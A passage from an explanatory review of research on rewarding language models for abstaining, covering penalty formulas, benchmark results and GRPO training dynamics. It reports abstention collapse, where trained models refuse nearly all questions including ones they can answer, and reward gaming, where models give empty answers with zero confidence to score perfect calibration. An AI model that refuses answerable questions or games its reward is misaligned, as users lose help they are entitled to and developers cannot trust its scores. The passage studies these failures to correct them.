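| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The first penalty removed almost half of the wrong answers but less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 wrong answers per 100, along with 19 right ones. This is roughly consistent with the formula, because about 88 per cent of the answers lost in that step were right, just below the 91 per cent needed to make answering worthwhile when an error loses 10 points.

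The results fit the formula less well elsewhere in the table. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 removed about two answers per 100, and roughly nine in ten of those were right, although the model should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 67 per cent. The model trained with a penalty of 1 scores slightly better than the one trained with 2, even when each error loses 2 points. Training therefore moved abstention in the right direction, but not exactly to the formula's threshold.

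In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1, an error scored −1 and an abstention scored *r*, which could be negative. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining only if *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2.

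| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 39% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 56% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 48% | 10% |

The first row is a useful check because abstaining could not improve the score there. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25 per cent chance of being right. Neither model abstained in that row, and both abstained more often each time the reward rose. With only about 100 test questions, any single figure could be off by several points, but chance cannot explain a rise from 0 to 100 per cent, or even from 0 to 41.

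Granite presumably abstained too often. It got 47 per cent of the questions right before this training, and some of its answers must have been more than 65 per cent likely to be right, yet after training it gave none of them. In open-ended mathematics it abstained too rarely. It answered "I don't know" so seldom that there was almost nothing for training to reward, and with a reward of −0.25 it never abstained. Training does not always find the behaviour that scores highest under the scoring rule.

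Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that scores of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 50 per cent however hard the questions are. They propose an abstention reward of 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of the model's recent attempts at a question that were right. This rewards abstaining on hard questions and penalises it on easy ones, but the threshold stays at 50 per cent, because abstaining is worth more than answering (2*p* − 1) exactly when *p* is below 0.5. The proposal doubles the advantage of the better choice, which might help a model learn faster. In practice, the researchers applied it as a correction during training, and it beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, a small advantage from a single training run.

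Terven and colleagues found no consistent gain from training Qwen3-14B with penalties for errors. They got better results by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate component to judge which of its answers to release. On TriviaQA, this raised coverage from 20 to 31 per cent compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, and cut the share of released answers that were wrong from 23 to 14.5 per cent. On another set of questions, it scored worse than abstaining every time. Each penalty training run used only 504 questions, so the results don't refute the more successful experiments, but they suggest that a penalty helps only to the extent that some part of the system can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

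### Announcing the payoffs in a prompt

Retraining a model for every use would be expensive. It is cheaper to write the payoffs into the prompt and ask the model to maximise its score, as a teacher might explain the marking before an exam. The model receives no actual reward, because it does not learn from the answer it gives.

Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They announced penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. At a penalty of 100, a model following the formula would abstain unless it was at least 99 per cent confident. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although they got between 6 and 36 per cent of the answers wrong. They rarely abstained on school mathematics either. In one case DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous and that,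 given the five-point penalty, "I don't know" was the safest answer, but it then gave a number, which was wrong.

Very hard science questions were an exception. GPT-4o abstained on 5 per cent of them with no announced penalty and on 21 per cent with a penalty of 100, though even the higher rate was far from optimal given the payoffs.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success by also announcing a reward for abstaining. Their prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also asked for a confidence score and included five principles about honesty and evidence. They tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97 per cent of the questions, and 53 per cent of its answers were wrong. With the full I-CALM prompt, it answered 56 per cent, and 36 per cent of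 those answers were wrong. When they removed only the point values, it answered 76 per cent, and 43 per cent of those answers were wrong.

They also required the model to give a best guess after each abstention. If these guesses are counted as answers, the model had withheld 64 per cent of its wrong answers but only 19 per cent of its right ones. Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain gave much less predictable results, because the instruction sets no threshold and each model applies its own. GPT-5 mini answered 29 per cent of the questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70 per cent and an older Llama model answered almost none.

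The researchers then announced some extreme payoffs to see whether GPT-5 mini followed the arithmetic.

| Right, wrong, abstain | Threshold these payoffs imply | Answers given that were wrong | Likely errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 40.0% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 47.4% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 77.6% |

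Raising the penalty a hundredfold should have stopped almost all answers, but it changed hardly anything. Offering 40 points for abstaining had a large effect, yet the model still answered many questions even though abstaining earned far more points than any answer could. The announced numbers seem to have worked more like hints about the desired behaviour than like payoffs. That would also explain why Mohamadi's team, which varied only the penalty and always gave 0 points for abstaining, saw so little change.

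These results pose a problem for the proposal to print thresholds in test instructions. Existing models would probably ignore many of the thresholds, so developers would have to train models to respond to them. Mohamadi's team tried this by varying the penalty during training and stating it in each prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. Newer models may well do better, and developers would have more reason to work on the problem if popular tests rewarded it.

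### Tests that penalise errors

Some tests already penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one, run by the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. Models answer without searching the web and are instructed to abstain unless they are confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error subtracts 1 point and an abstention subtracts nothing.

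When the test was new, in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have come fourth. The table shows some of those results and the leader on a revised version from October 2026, as reported on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The figures for wrong answers and some of the scores are estimated from the published rates.

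| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, revised test) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

GPT-5 tied for the most right answers but ranked below Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got fewer than half as many right and abstained far more often. GPT-5 would have ranked higher of the two if the test had counted only right answers.

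The best score has since risen from 5 to 67, mostly because models can answer more questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus gave wrong answers to about half of the questions it did not get right, and abstained or gave partly right answers on the rest. For Claude Fable 5.2, the share of wrong answers is slightly higher, around 57 per cent. The two versions of the test are not strictly comparable, since the revision removed questions that had become too easy. But the leading model still seems to guess on many of the questions it cannot answer, and it would gain up to 12 points by abstaining on the ones it gets wrong.

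Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, guessed even more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed it scoring 43 on the previous version of the test, just behind GPT-6 Astra, which led with 44. Fable 5.1 got 67 per cent of the questions right, and its score implies that it got about 24 per cent wrong, nearly three-quarters of those it did not get right.

Other models guess much less. On the revised test, two Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers to only 4 per cent of the questions they did not get right. The next lowest figure was 8 per cent, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a model that rarely guesses does not necessarily know much. A high overall score also does not prove that a model is cautious enough for medical use, because with a penalty of 1, a model gains on average by giving any answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right.

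One of the main rankings now gives models some reason to abstain, which Kalai's team complained in 2025 that the main rankings did not do. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience is now one of the nine tests behind the company's general ranking of models. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a serious fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement, so a fabricated document scores no worse than handing in nothing.

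### Jurors had no score to maximise

Nobody scored Scottish jurors, and the law neither rewarded nor penalised them for choosing not proven, so a juror who had decided to acquit lost nothing by choosing it over not guilty. A model scored only on whether its answer is right forgoes the chance of a point when it abstains. It is therefore unsurprising that mock jurors chose not proven so readily while many models rarely abstain.

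The formula cannot explain why mock jurors convicted less often when a third verdict was available, because adding that verdict did not change the legal consequences of convicting or acquitting. A court could try to influence how jurors understood the third verdict only through the judge's directions.

A model that is given its payoffs in a prompt is more like a juror. Both receive a description of the consequences but no reward afterwards, and both can respond more to how the options are presented than to what they are worth. The reasons may be quite different, since a juror has views about guilt and punishment, while the model's response comes from earlier training. Developers can change that training, but they have to choose a number for the penalty, whereas Scottish courts never put a number on reasonable doubt.

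## How training can make abstention the default

A model rewarded 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error should learn to abstain only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. But some training runs lead to abstention collapse, in which the model comes to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it used to answer correctly, and then stops learning.

The threshold formula describes what a perfect score-maximiser would do. Training changes a model a little at a time, in response to whatever it has just tried, so whether the model reaches the formula's threshold depends on the attempts it makes.

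### What one group of attempts teaches

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and a program or another model scores each one. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The further a score is from the average, the larger the change.

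Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, gives five wrong answers and abstains three times. The average score is −5/8, or −0.625. Each abstention is 0.625 above the average, so training makes abstaining more likely, even though no attempt answered the question correctly. The table compares this group with three others.

| Eight attempts | Average | Right answer's lead | Abstention's lead | Wrong answer's lead |
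|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong, 3 abstentions | −0.625 | – | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 1 right, 4 wrong, 3 abstentions | −0.375 | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 4 right, 1 wrong, 3 abstentions | +0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −1.375 |
| 8 abstentions | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Training favors abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. That is reasonable if the model cannot learn the answer. But a model that finds the right answer on one attempt in 20 will never find it in about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts. In those groups, training discourages the model from trying a question it might have learned to answer.

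In the last row, every attempt scores the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. Learning slows gradually as the model abstains more often. If the model abstains 90 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of its groups contain only abstentions, and if it abstains 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent do. A right answer in one of the remaining groups still gets a strong boost, but those groups become rare.

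A milder penalty may not help, because standard GRPO also divides each lead by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the first row, this makes the abstention's lead about 1.3 whether an error loses 1 point or 9, since a larger penalty increases the lead and the standard deviation by the same factor.

### How the habit spreads to easy questions

This matters mainly because training a model to abstain on hard questions can also make it abstain on easy ones. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training ends up close to the formula's threshold in a simplified model with a separate setting for each question. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that makes "I don't know" more likely after a hard question can have the same effect on an easy one.

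In their analysis, a condition for collapse is that answering every question loses points on average. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on half of its questions and 20 per cent on the rest, or 55 per cent overall. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, answering everything earns 0.10 points per question, so the condition is not met. With a penalty of 4.5, answering everything loses almost 1.5 points per question. The best policy is then to answer only the easy half, but a model can avoid most of the loss faster by abstaining more often on all questions.

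Che and colleagues simulated this case. When the model had a strong internal signal of which questions were easy, the best policy answered 47 per cent of them, but the trained model answered none.

Developers usually add a second force to training, an anchor that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show that the usual version of this anchor weakens along with the reward signal, so it may not prevent a collapse. If *a* is the probability that the model answers, both forces contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the anchor is weakest when the model has moved furthest from its original behaviour.

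A developer who watches only the average reward may not notice that a model is learning to abstain on everything. If answering everything scores −1.5 and abstaining on everything scores 0, the reward keeps rising as the model stops answering, which looks like successful training. Tracking the share of questions answered would reveal the problem.

### Models that stopped answering

In a pilot study for *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions with the 1, 0 and −1 reward. Early in training, among the groups that affected abstention, those containing only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common, which pushed the models towards abstaining from the start. The researchers call this the "abstention trap". In later tests of Llama with three batch sizes, accuracy dropped early at every size. At the smallest, 64, the model soon abstained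 on every question and stopped learning.

The table shows their main results on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, including those for KARL, their own remedy.

| Training | Llama right | Llama wrong | Llama abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
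| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Rewarding only right answers raised Llama's accuracy from 39 to 56 per cent, so the model could learn to answer many more questions. With the 1, 0 and −1 reward, its accuracy ended slightly below where it began. This suggests that making abstention attractive early on stopped the model from exploring answers it could have learned.

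Abstaining on 83 per cent of questions may still be reasonable for a weak model. If an error loses one point, Qwen scores 6.8 per 100 questions after training with the 1, 0 and −1 reward, compared with 2.1 after KARL and −21.5 before any training. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL partly because their reliability measure penalises abstention more heavily. Abstaining on every question is too much, because the model scores 0 and gives up answers it would have got right.

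Che and colleagues tested whether a collapsed model could still answer questions correctly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points, and required the model to begin each response by choosing whether to answer or refuse. They tested it on 500 other questions that it could usually answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 1 per cent within ten updates. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

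In a control run, the hard questions no longer contributed to the reward signal but everything else stayed the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at almost 100 per cent. So in the original run, training on the hard questions had made the model stop answering easy questions it knew the answers to.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten updates but recovered after more than 6,000. So a collapse isn't always permanent, though few developers would continue a run that long in the hope of recovery.

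Collapse also occurred in mathematics, where a model can work out an answer instead of remembering it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school problems. When the model answered, it was initially right 70 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, answering every problem would break even with a penalty of about 2.3 for each wrong answer.

| Penalty for an error | Accuracy needed to break even | Abstained after training |
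|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (both runs) |

With the harshest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Its accuracy reached only 77 to 80 per cent, well short of the 90 per cent needed for answering to be worthwhile. With a penalty of 2.9, answering lost points at first, but accuracy passed 75 per cent within 40 updates, so answering became worthwhile before the model stopped attempting problems. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between attempts improving and attempts disappearing. They suggest the same race could explain why Mohamadi and colleagues saw a temporary excess of abstention under one penalty and a complete collapse under a harsher one.

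How often a model abstains before this training also affects the result. The Granite model that never abstained on mathematics when the reward for abstaining was −0.25 got 66 per cent of the problems right. Jha and colleagues also tried first teaching it to reply "I don't know" to problems it had got wrong. With the same reward, this version abstained on 81 per cent of the problems and got only 9 per cent right. The preliminary teaching probably explains some of the difference by itself, but the contrast also fits the way training compares attempts within a group. Training cannot reinforce abstention if no attempt abstains, and it does so readily if many do.

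*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that can choose a safe fallback instead of attempting a task. It proves that the learning signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome approaches certainty. With a fixed reward, the model may therefore end up always taking the fallback or never learn to use it, depending on its initial behaviour and the size of the fallback's reward.

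These language models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A more knowledgeable model is less likely to lose points by answering everything, but it still could if the penalty were harsh. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on AA-Omniscience, which is enough to gain points by answering everything with a penalty of 1, but not with a penalty of 9.

### Why TruthRL kept answering

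The same reward has also worked well. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1, 0 and −1 to train the same two models as the KARL pilot on the CRAG set of factual questions. When Llama was given documents retrieved for each question, training reduced its wrong answers from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent and raised its right answers from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. It abstained on the other 24 per cent. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5 per cent of the time.

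The result was also not very sensitive to the reward for abstaining. The model abstained on 15 per cent of questions when the reward was −0.5 and on 34 per cent when it was 0.5. By contrast, a similar change in the reward took Granite from never abstaining on medical questions to always abstaining.

Wei and colleagues explain the balance by saying that training encourages abstaining when a group has only wrong answers and abstentions, and discourages it when the group has at least one right answer. The second claim is too simple, because an abstention still scores above the average when one attempt is right and four are wrong. But the right answer gains more in such a group, and abstention did become less common in groups with a right answer as training went on.

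Che and colleagues reconcile TruthRL with their own findings mainly through the condition that answering every question must lose points. Retrieved documents can supply answers the model doesn't know, which makes this condition less likely to hold. The published figures for Llama support this. It started with more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG with documents, but with 39 per cent right and 55 per cent wrong on NaturalQuestions in the KARL experiments.

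The explanation fits TruthRL's other results less well. Without documents, Qwen began with 31 per cent right and 48 per cent wrong on CRAG, so the condition for collapse probably held. After training, it abstained on 66 per cent of questions but still got 25 per cent right and only 9 per cent wrong. This is consistent with the analysis, which treats the condition as necessary for collapse but not sufficient, so the condition alone can't predict which runs will collapse.

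They also warn that a rising reward is not evidence of safety, because the reward rises during a collapse too. The warning is fair in general but hardly applies to TruthRL, because Wei and colleagues reported the share of correct answers as well as the reward.

TruthRL's small penalty also avoided a problem caused by dividing by the spread of scores. Suppose seven attempts abstain and the eighth answers. After the division, the eighth attempt's lead is about 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A model that rarely answers will therefore learn to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the developers chose a penalty of 9 to demand 90 per cent confidence. TruthRL's penalty of 1 already implied a threshold of 50 per cent, so the division did not change it.

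### Changing what abstention earns

One way to prevent excessive abstention is to make the reward for abstaining depend on how well the model does on each question. TIAR, by Pan and colleagues, adjusts this reward by 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the fraction of the model's answers that are correct, not counting abstentions. If the model answers a question correctly four times, answers incorrectly once and abstains three times, *p* is 0.8 and the reward for each abstention falls by 0.6.

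TIAR adds the adjustment after comparing each attempt with the group. Adding it directly to the reward would raise the group's average reward on hard questions, so a rare right answer would exceed that average by less. When Pan and colleagues tried that version, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ordinary reward.

However, TIAR is not designed to prevent the collapse that begins with hard questions. In the group of five wrong answers and three abstentions, *p* is 0, so each abstention gains a full point, which raises its lead after division by the spread from about 1.3 to 2.3. TIAR seems best suited to a model that already answers a fair share of its training questions.

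Its main drawback is the computing it needs. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and another language model judges them. Training one model for just 20 updates took 107 GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran). Ordinary GRPO also needs several attempts, so the adjustment adds little computing. The judge's mistakes are harder to avoid, and each one rewards or penalises the wrong behaviour. Pan and colleagues also used this small judge model in their tests, where it agreed with human assessors only 82 per cent of the time.

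KARL deals with the hard groups more directly. If at least one attempt in the group is right, it treats the question as within the model's knowledge, and abstaining scores −1, the same as an error. If no attempt is right, abstaining scores 1. The method repeats this check throughout training, so which questions count as within the model's knowledge changes as the model learns.

That rule alone did not prevent excessive caution. When Gao and colleagues used it from the start, Llama got only 36 per cent of NaturalQuestions right and abstained on half. They added an earlier stage in which, for half of the training questions, right answers earn a reward and anything else scores 0. On those questions, a group of five wrong answers and three abstentions all score the same, so training no longer favours abstaining. After this stage, Llama got 50.6 per cent right and 31.4 per cent wrong. The second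 stage used the boundary rule for every question, which reduced wrong answers by 14.7 per 100 questions and right answers by 7.9.

When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers on every question in the first stage, the model lost the ability to abstain and never regained it in the second, because it produced no abstentions to reinforce. The proportion of questions rewarded this way therefore needs to be chosen carefully. The researchers also had to choose in advance when to switch stages.

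The boundary rule also encourages some guessing. If a model is right on one attempt in ten, a group of eight attempts contains at least one right answer 57 per cent of the time. In those groups, training penalises abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer, even though nine out of ten of the model's answers are wrong. This may be one reason both models gave more wrong answers after KARL than after training with the 1, 0 and −1 reward.

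According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) presents a method for search agents that also adapts the abstention reward during training.

*Abstain-R1* rewards abstention only on questions that nobody could answer from the information given. A model earns 0.3 for abstaining on one of these and another 0.7 for correctly stating what is missing. It loses a point for abstaining on an answerable question, but nothing for answering it wrongly. This strongly discourages the model from abstaining on everything, but it also discourages "I don't know". A model does better to guess when it can't solve an answerable question, so the method suits only "undetermined" replies. Developers also need to label in advance which training questions are answerable.

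### Deciding later which answers to release

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question, and the system also produces a confidence score *c* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 2 points plus 1 − (1 − *c*)², and a wrong one earns 1 − *c*². At 90 per cent confidence, a right answer earns 2.99 and a wrong one earns 0.19. At 20 per cent confidence, a wrong answer earns 0.96. Low confidence therefore reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, but the model must still give one. After training, software releases only the answers whose confidence is above a chosen threshold.

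The 2 points are necessary because, without them, a model could improve its score by giving bad answers to hard questions and reporting 0. A model that was right 30 per cent of the time and reported 0.3 would then average 0.79, whereas one that was always wrong and reported 0 would earn 1.

In three runs with the 1.5B model, coverage rose from 47 to around 80 per cent, and accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent. One run with the 7B model ended with 98 per cent coverage and 94 per cent accuracy. The threshold is also easy to change, so the same trained model could be used with a threshold of 95 per cent confidence in a hospital and 50 per cent in a quiz app. The separate filter that Terven and colleagues trained has the same advantage.

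The system has to generate every answer, even those it will withhold. It also needs a reliable confidence score. Che and colleagues got theirs from a small added component that reads the model's internal state. With the 1.5B model, this component still withheld many correct answers. They tested only short factual answers that a program could grade, and did not test confidence that the model states in words.

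Bottman and Oblomkov suggest instead starting training with a generous reward and making it harsher once the model has improved. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small penalty for errors and raising it, for example to 3, only when the model gets more than 75 per cent of its answers right.

They tested the schedule on logic puzzles, where the easy option was an unsupported claim rather than an abstention. Models trained with the harsher reward from the start gave the honest verdict on only 20 to 47 per cent of the relevant puzzles by the end. A model trained first with a generous reward and then with the harsher one ended at 78 to 82 per cent in three runs. The preliminary phase took 200 extra updates. They kept the penalty fixed in their abstention experiments, so it is still unknown whether the schedule prevents abstention collapse.

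### Avoidance by jurors and by models

A model that abstains too often can look lazy. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that training on questions with missing information made a model's reasoning much shorter on average. The researchers suggest the model had partly learned to associate short reasoning with successful abstention. From the outside, the model's behavior resembles that of a juror who chooses not proven because she is tired of thinking about the case.

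The juror would be sparing herself effort, or the discomfort of condemning or clearing someone, whereas the model's shorter reasoning can be a by-product of which attempts earned a reward. The same researchers found that a model might detect that information was missing and then keep reasoning unnecessarily, which we would not expect if it were trying to save effort.

Abstention collapse also depends on a model applying what it learns from one question to others. Jurors usually hear only one trial, so a hard case is unlikely to lead them to choose not proven in an easy one. A sheriff who decided cases every week could have formed that habit, but sheriffs received no score that would have reinforced it.

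## What an abstention reveals about a model's confidence

An abstention shows only roughly how confident a model is. A model that answers only when it is at least 75 per cent sure will abstain when it is 74 per cent sure and also when it has no idea. A user who reads "I don't know" can't tell these cases apart, although at 74 per cent the withheld answer would usually have been right.

Not proven was ambiguous in the same way, because jurors could vote for it whether they believed the accused was guilty or could not decide between the two accounts. A court did not need to know which was the case, but people who use AI models often need to know how likely an answer is. A doctor might test for a disease with a 70 per cent probability and ignore one with a 2 per cent probability, but a model could abstain in both cases.

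An abstention doesn't show how confident the model was, so a model can abstain at a sensible rate and still be badly calibrated. Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Each answers 60, getting 90 per cent of them right, and abstains on 40, where its best guess would be right 30 per cent of the time. The first model's confidence matches these rates, while the second's is 99 per cent on the questions it answers and 1 per cent on the rest. With a confidence threshold of 75 per cent, the two models behave identically and have the same numbers of answers, errors and abstentions. If the threshold rises to 95 per cent, the first model abstains on everything, while the second still answers 60 questions and gets six wrong.

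### Rewarding stated confidence

Developers can instead train a model to give a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with every answer, and scored it by

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²,

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast was.

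Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the model gives a probability of 0.7, it scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when the answer is right and −0.7² = −0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. Giving 1 scores 1 or −1, for an average of 0.40, and giving 0.5 averages 0.45. If the answer's true probability of being right is *p* and the model gives *q*, the average score is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and giving its true probability.

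This reward is closely related to the penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) that Kalai and colleagues proposed for errors in a test with threshold *t*. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that adding up such tests over all thresholds gives a reward for honest confidence. A model that states 0.7 is in effect answering at every threshold below 0.7 and abstaining at every threshold above it. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the total is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the reward above. An abstention shows whether the model would answer at only one of those thresholds.

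Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions about sets of paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also trained a version that earned 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a score of 0 means perfect calibration.

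| Reward in training | Right | Calibration error | Right, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Correctness minus squared gap | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The models trained with the confidence reward and the abstention reward were equally accurate on the original task, but the abstention-trained model's calibration error was ten times as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that model, because it never had to state a confidence until the test, when the researchers also told it not to abstain. The result shows that learning when to abstain doesn't teach a model to put a number on its confidence. It doesn't show that abstention training makes calibration worse, since the abstention-trained model was slightly better calibrated than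 the one rewarded only for right answers.

A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. A low error can also be luck. For example, the model rewarded only for right answers stated a confidence of 85 to 100 per cent in almost every answer, so it looked well calibrated on common-sense questions, where it happened to be right about 90 per cent of the time. Testers need question sets of varying difficulty to detect this kind of luck.

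### When giving up earns more than trying

The confidence reward works only if right answers earn enough, so Che and colleagues added 2 points for a right answer to theirs. When Damani and colleagues based the reward on the squared gap alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to zero. They prevented this by applying the reward only to the part of the response where the model assessed its confidence, which kept accuracy at 62 per cent with a calibration error of 0.08.

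Tan and colleagues also tested rewards that kept the point for a right answer but gave the squared gap more weight. If the squared gap counts double, an honest answer earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative when *p* is below 50 per cent. A model that replies "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so it does better to reply that way to any question it would probably get wrong. Developers who use this reward have created an abstention option with a threshold of 50 per cent, perhaps without meaning to.

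The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B was right after training with four of the rewards. The reading questions resemble those in the previous experiment, and the mathematics questions come from a set of advanced problems.

| Reward in training | Reading, easy | Reading, medium | Reading, hard | Maths, easy | Maths, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
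| Correctness minus squared gap | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Correctness minus twice the gap | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Squared gap only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the weight removed about a sixth of the right answers to easy reading questions and more than half of the right answers to hard ones, as we would expect if the model abstained mainly where it was likely to fail. In mathematics it abstained on easy problems too, much as happens in abstention collapse. The same reward did almost no harm on another set of mathematics problems, so a developer who tried it only there would not have noticed the flaw.

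A model trained with a mathematically sound reward can still have low accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested another reward that never makes giving up a better strategy than an honest attempt, but accuracy on the easy advanced problems was still only 33 per cent after training with it. Sound rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence generally produced less overconfident models.

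### Calibrated but uninformative

A model's confidence helps in deciding which answers to trust only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't ensure this. If a model's confidence is 60 per cent for every answer, and 60 per cent of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to choose which answers to release, and their results illustrate the difference. For comparison, they asked the unmodified Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true and converted its response into a probability, using 500 graded examples to correct for overconfidence. The correction made the probabilities more accurate but did not change their order, so a right answer on TriviaQA scored higher than a wrong one about 78 per cent of the time both before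 and after it. With the separate component, this rose to 85 per cent.

| Threshold | Baseline answered | Of those, wrong | Trained component answered | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 40% | 23% | 41% | 16% |
| 85% | 0.1% | 0% | 21% | 11% |

At the higher threshold, the baseline released two answers out of 2,000. The model had answered many more of the questions correctly, but its score was too uninformative to pick out a group of answers that were 85 per cent likely to be right. The problem was the score rather than excessive caution, so lowering the threshold would release more answers without making the score more informative.

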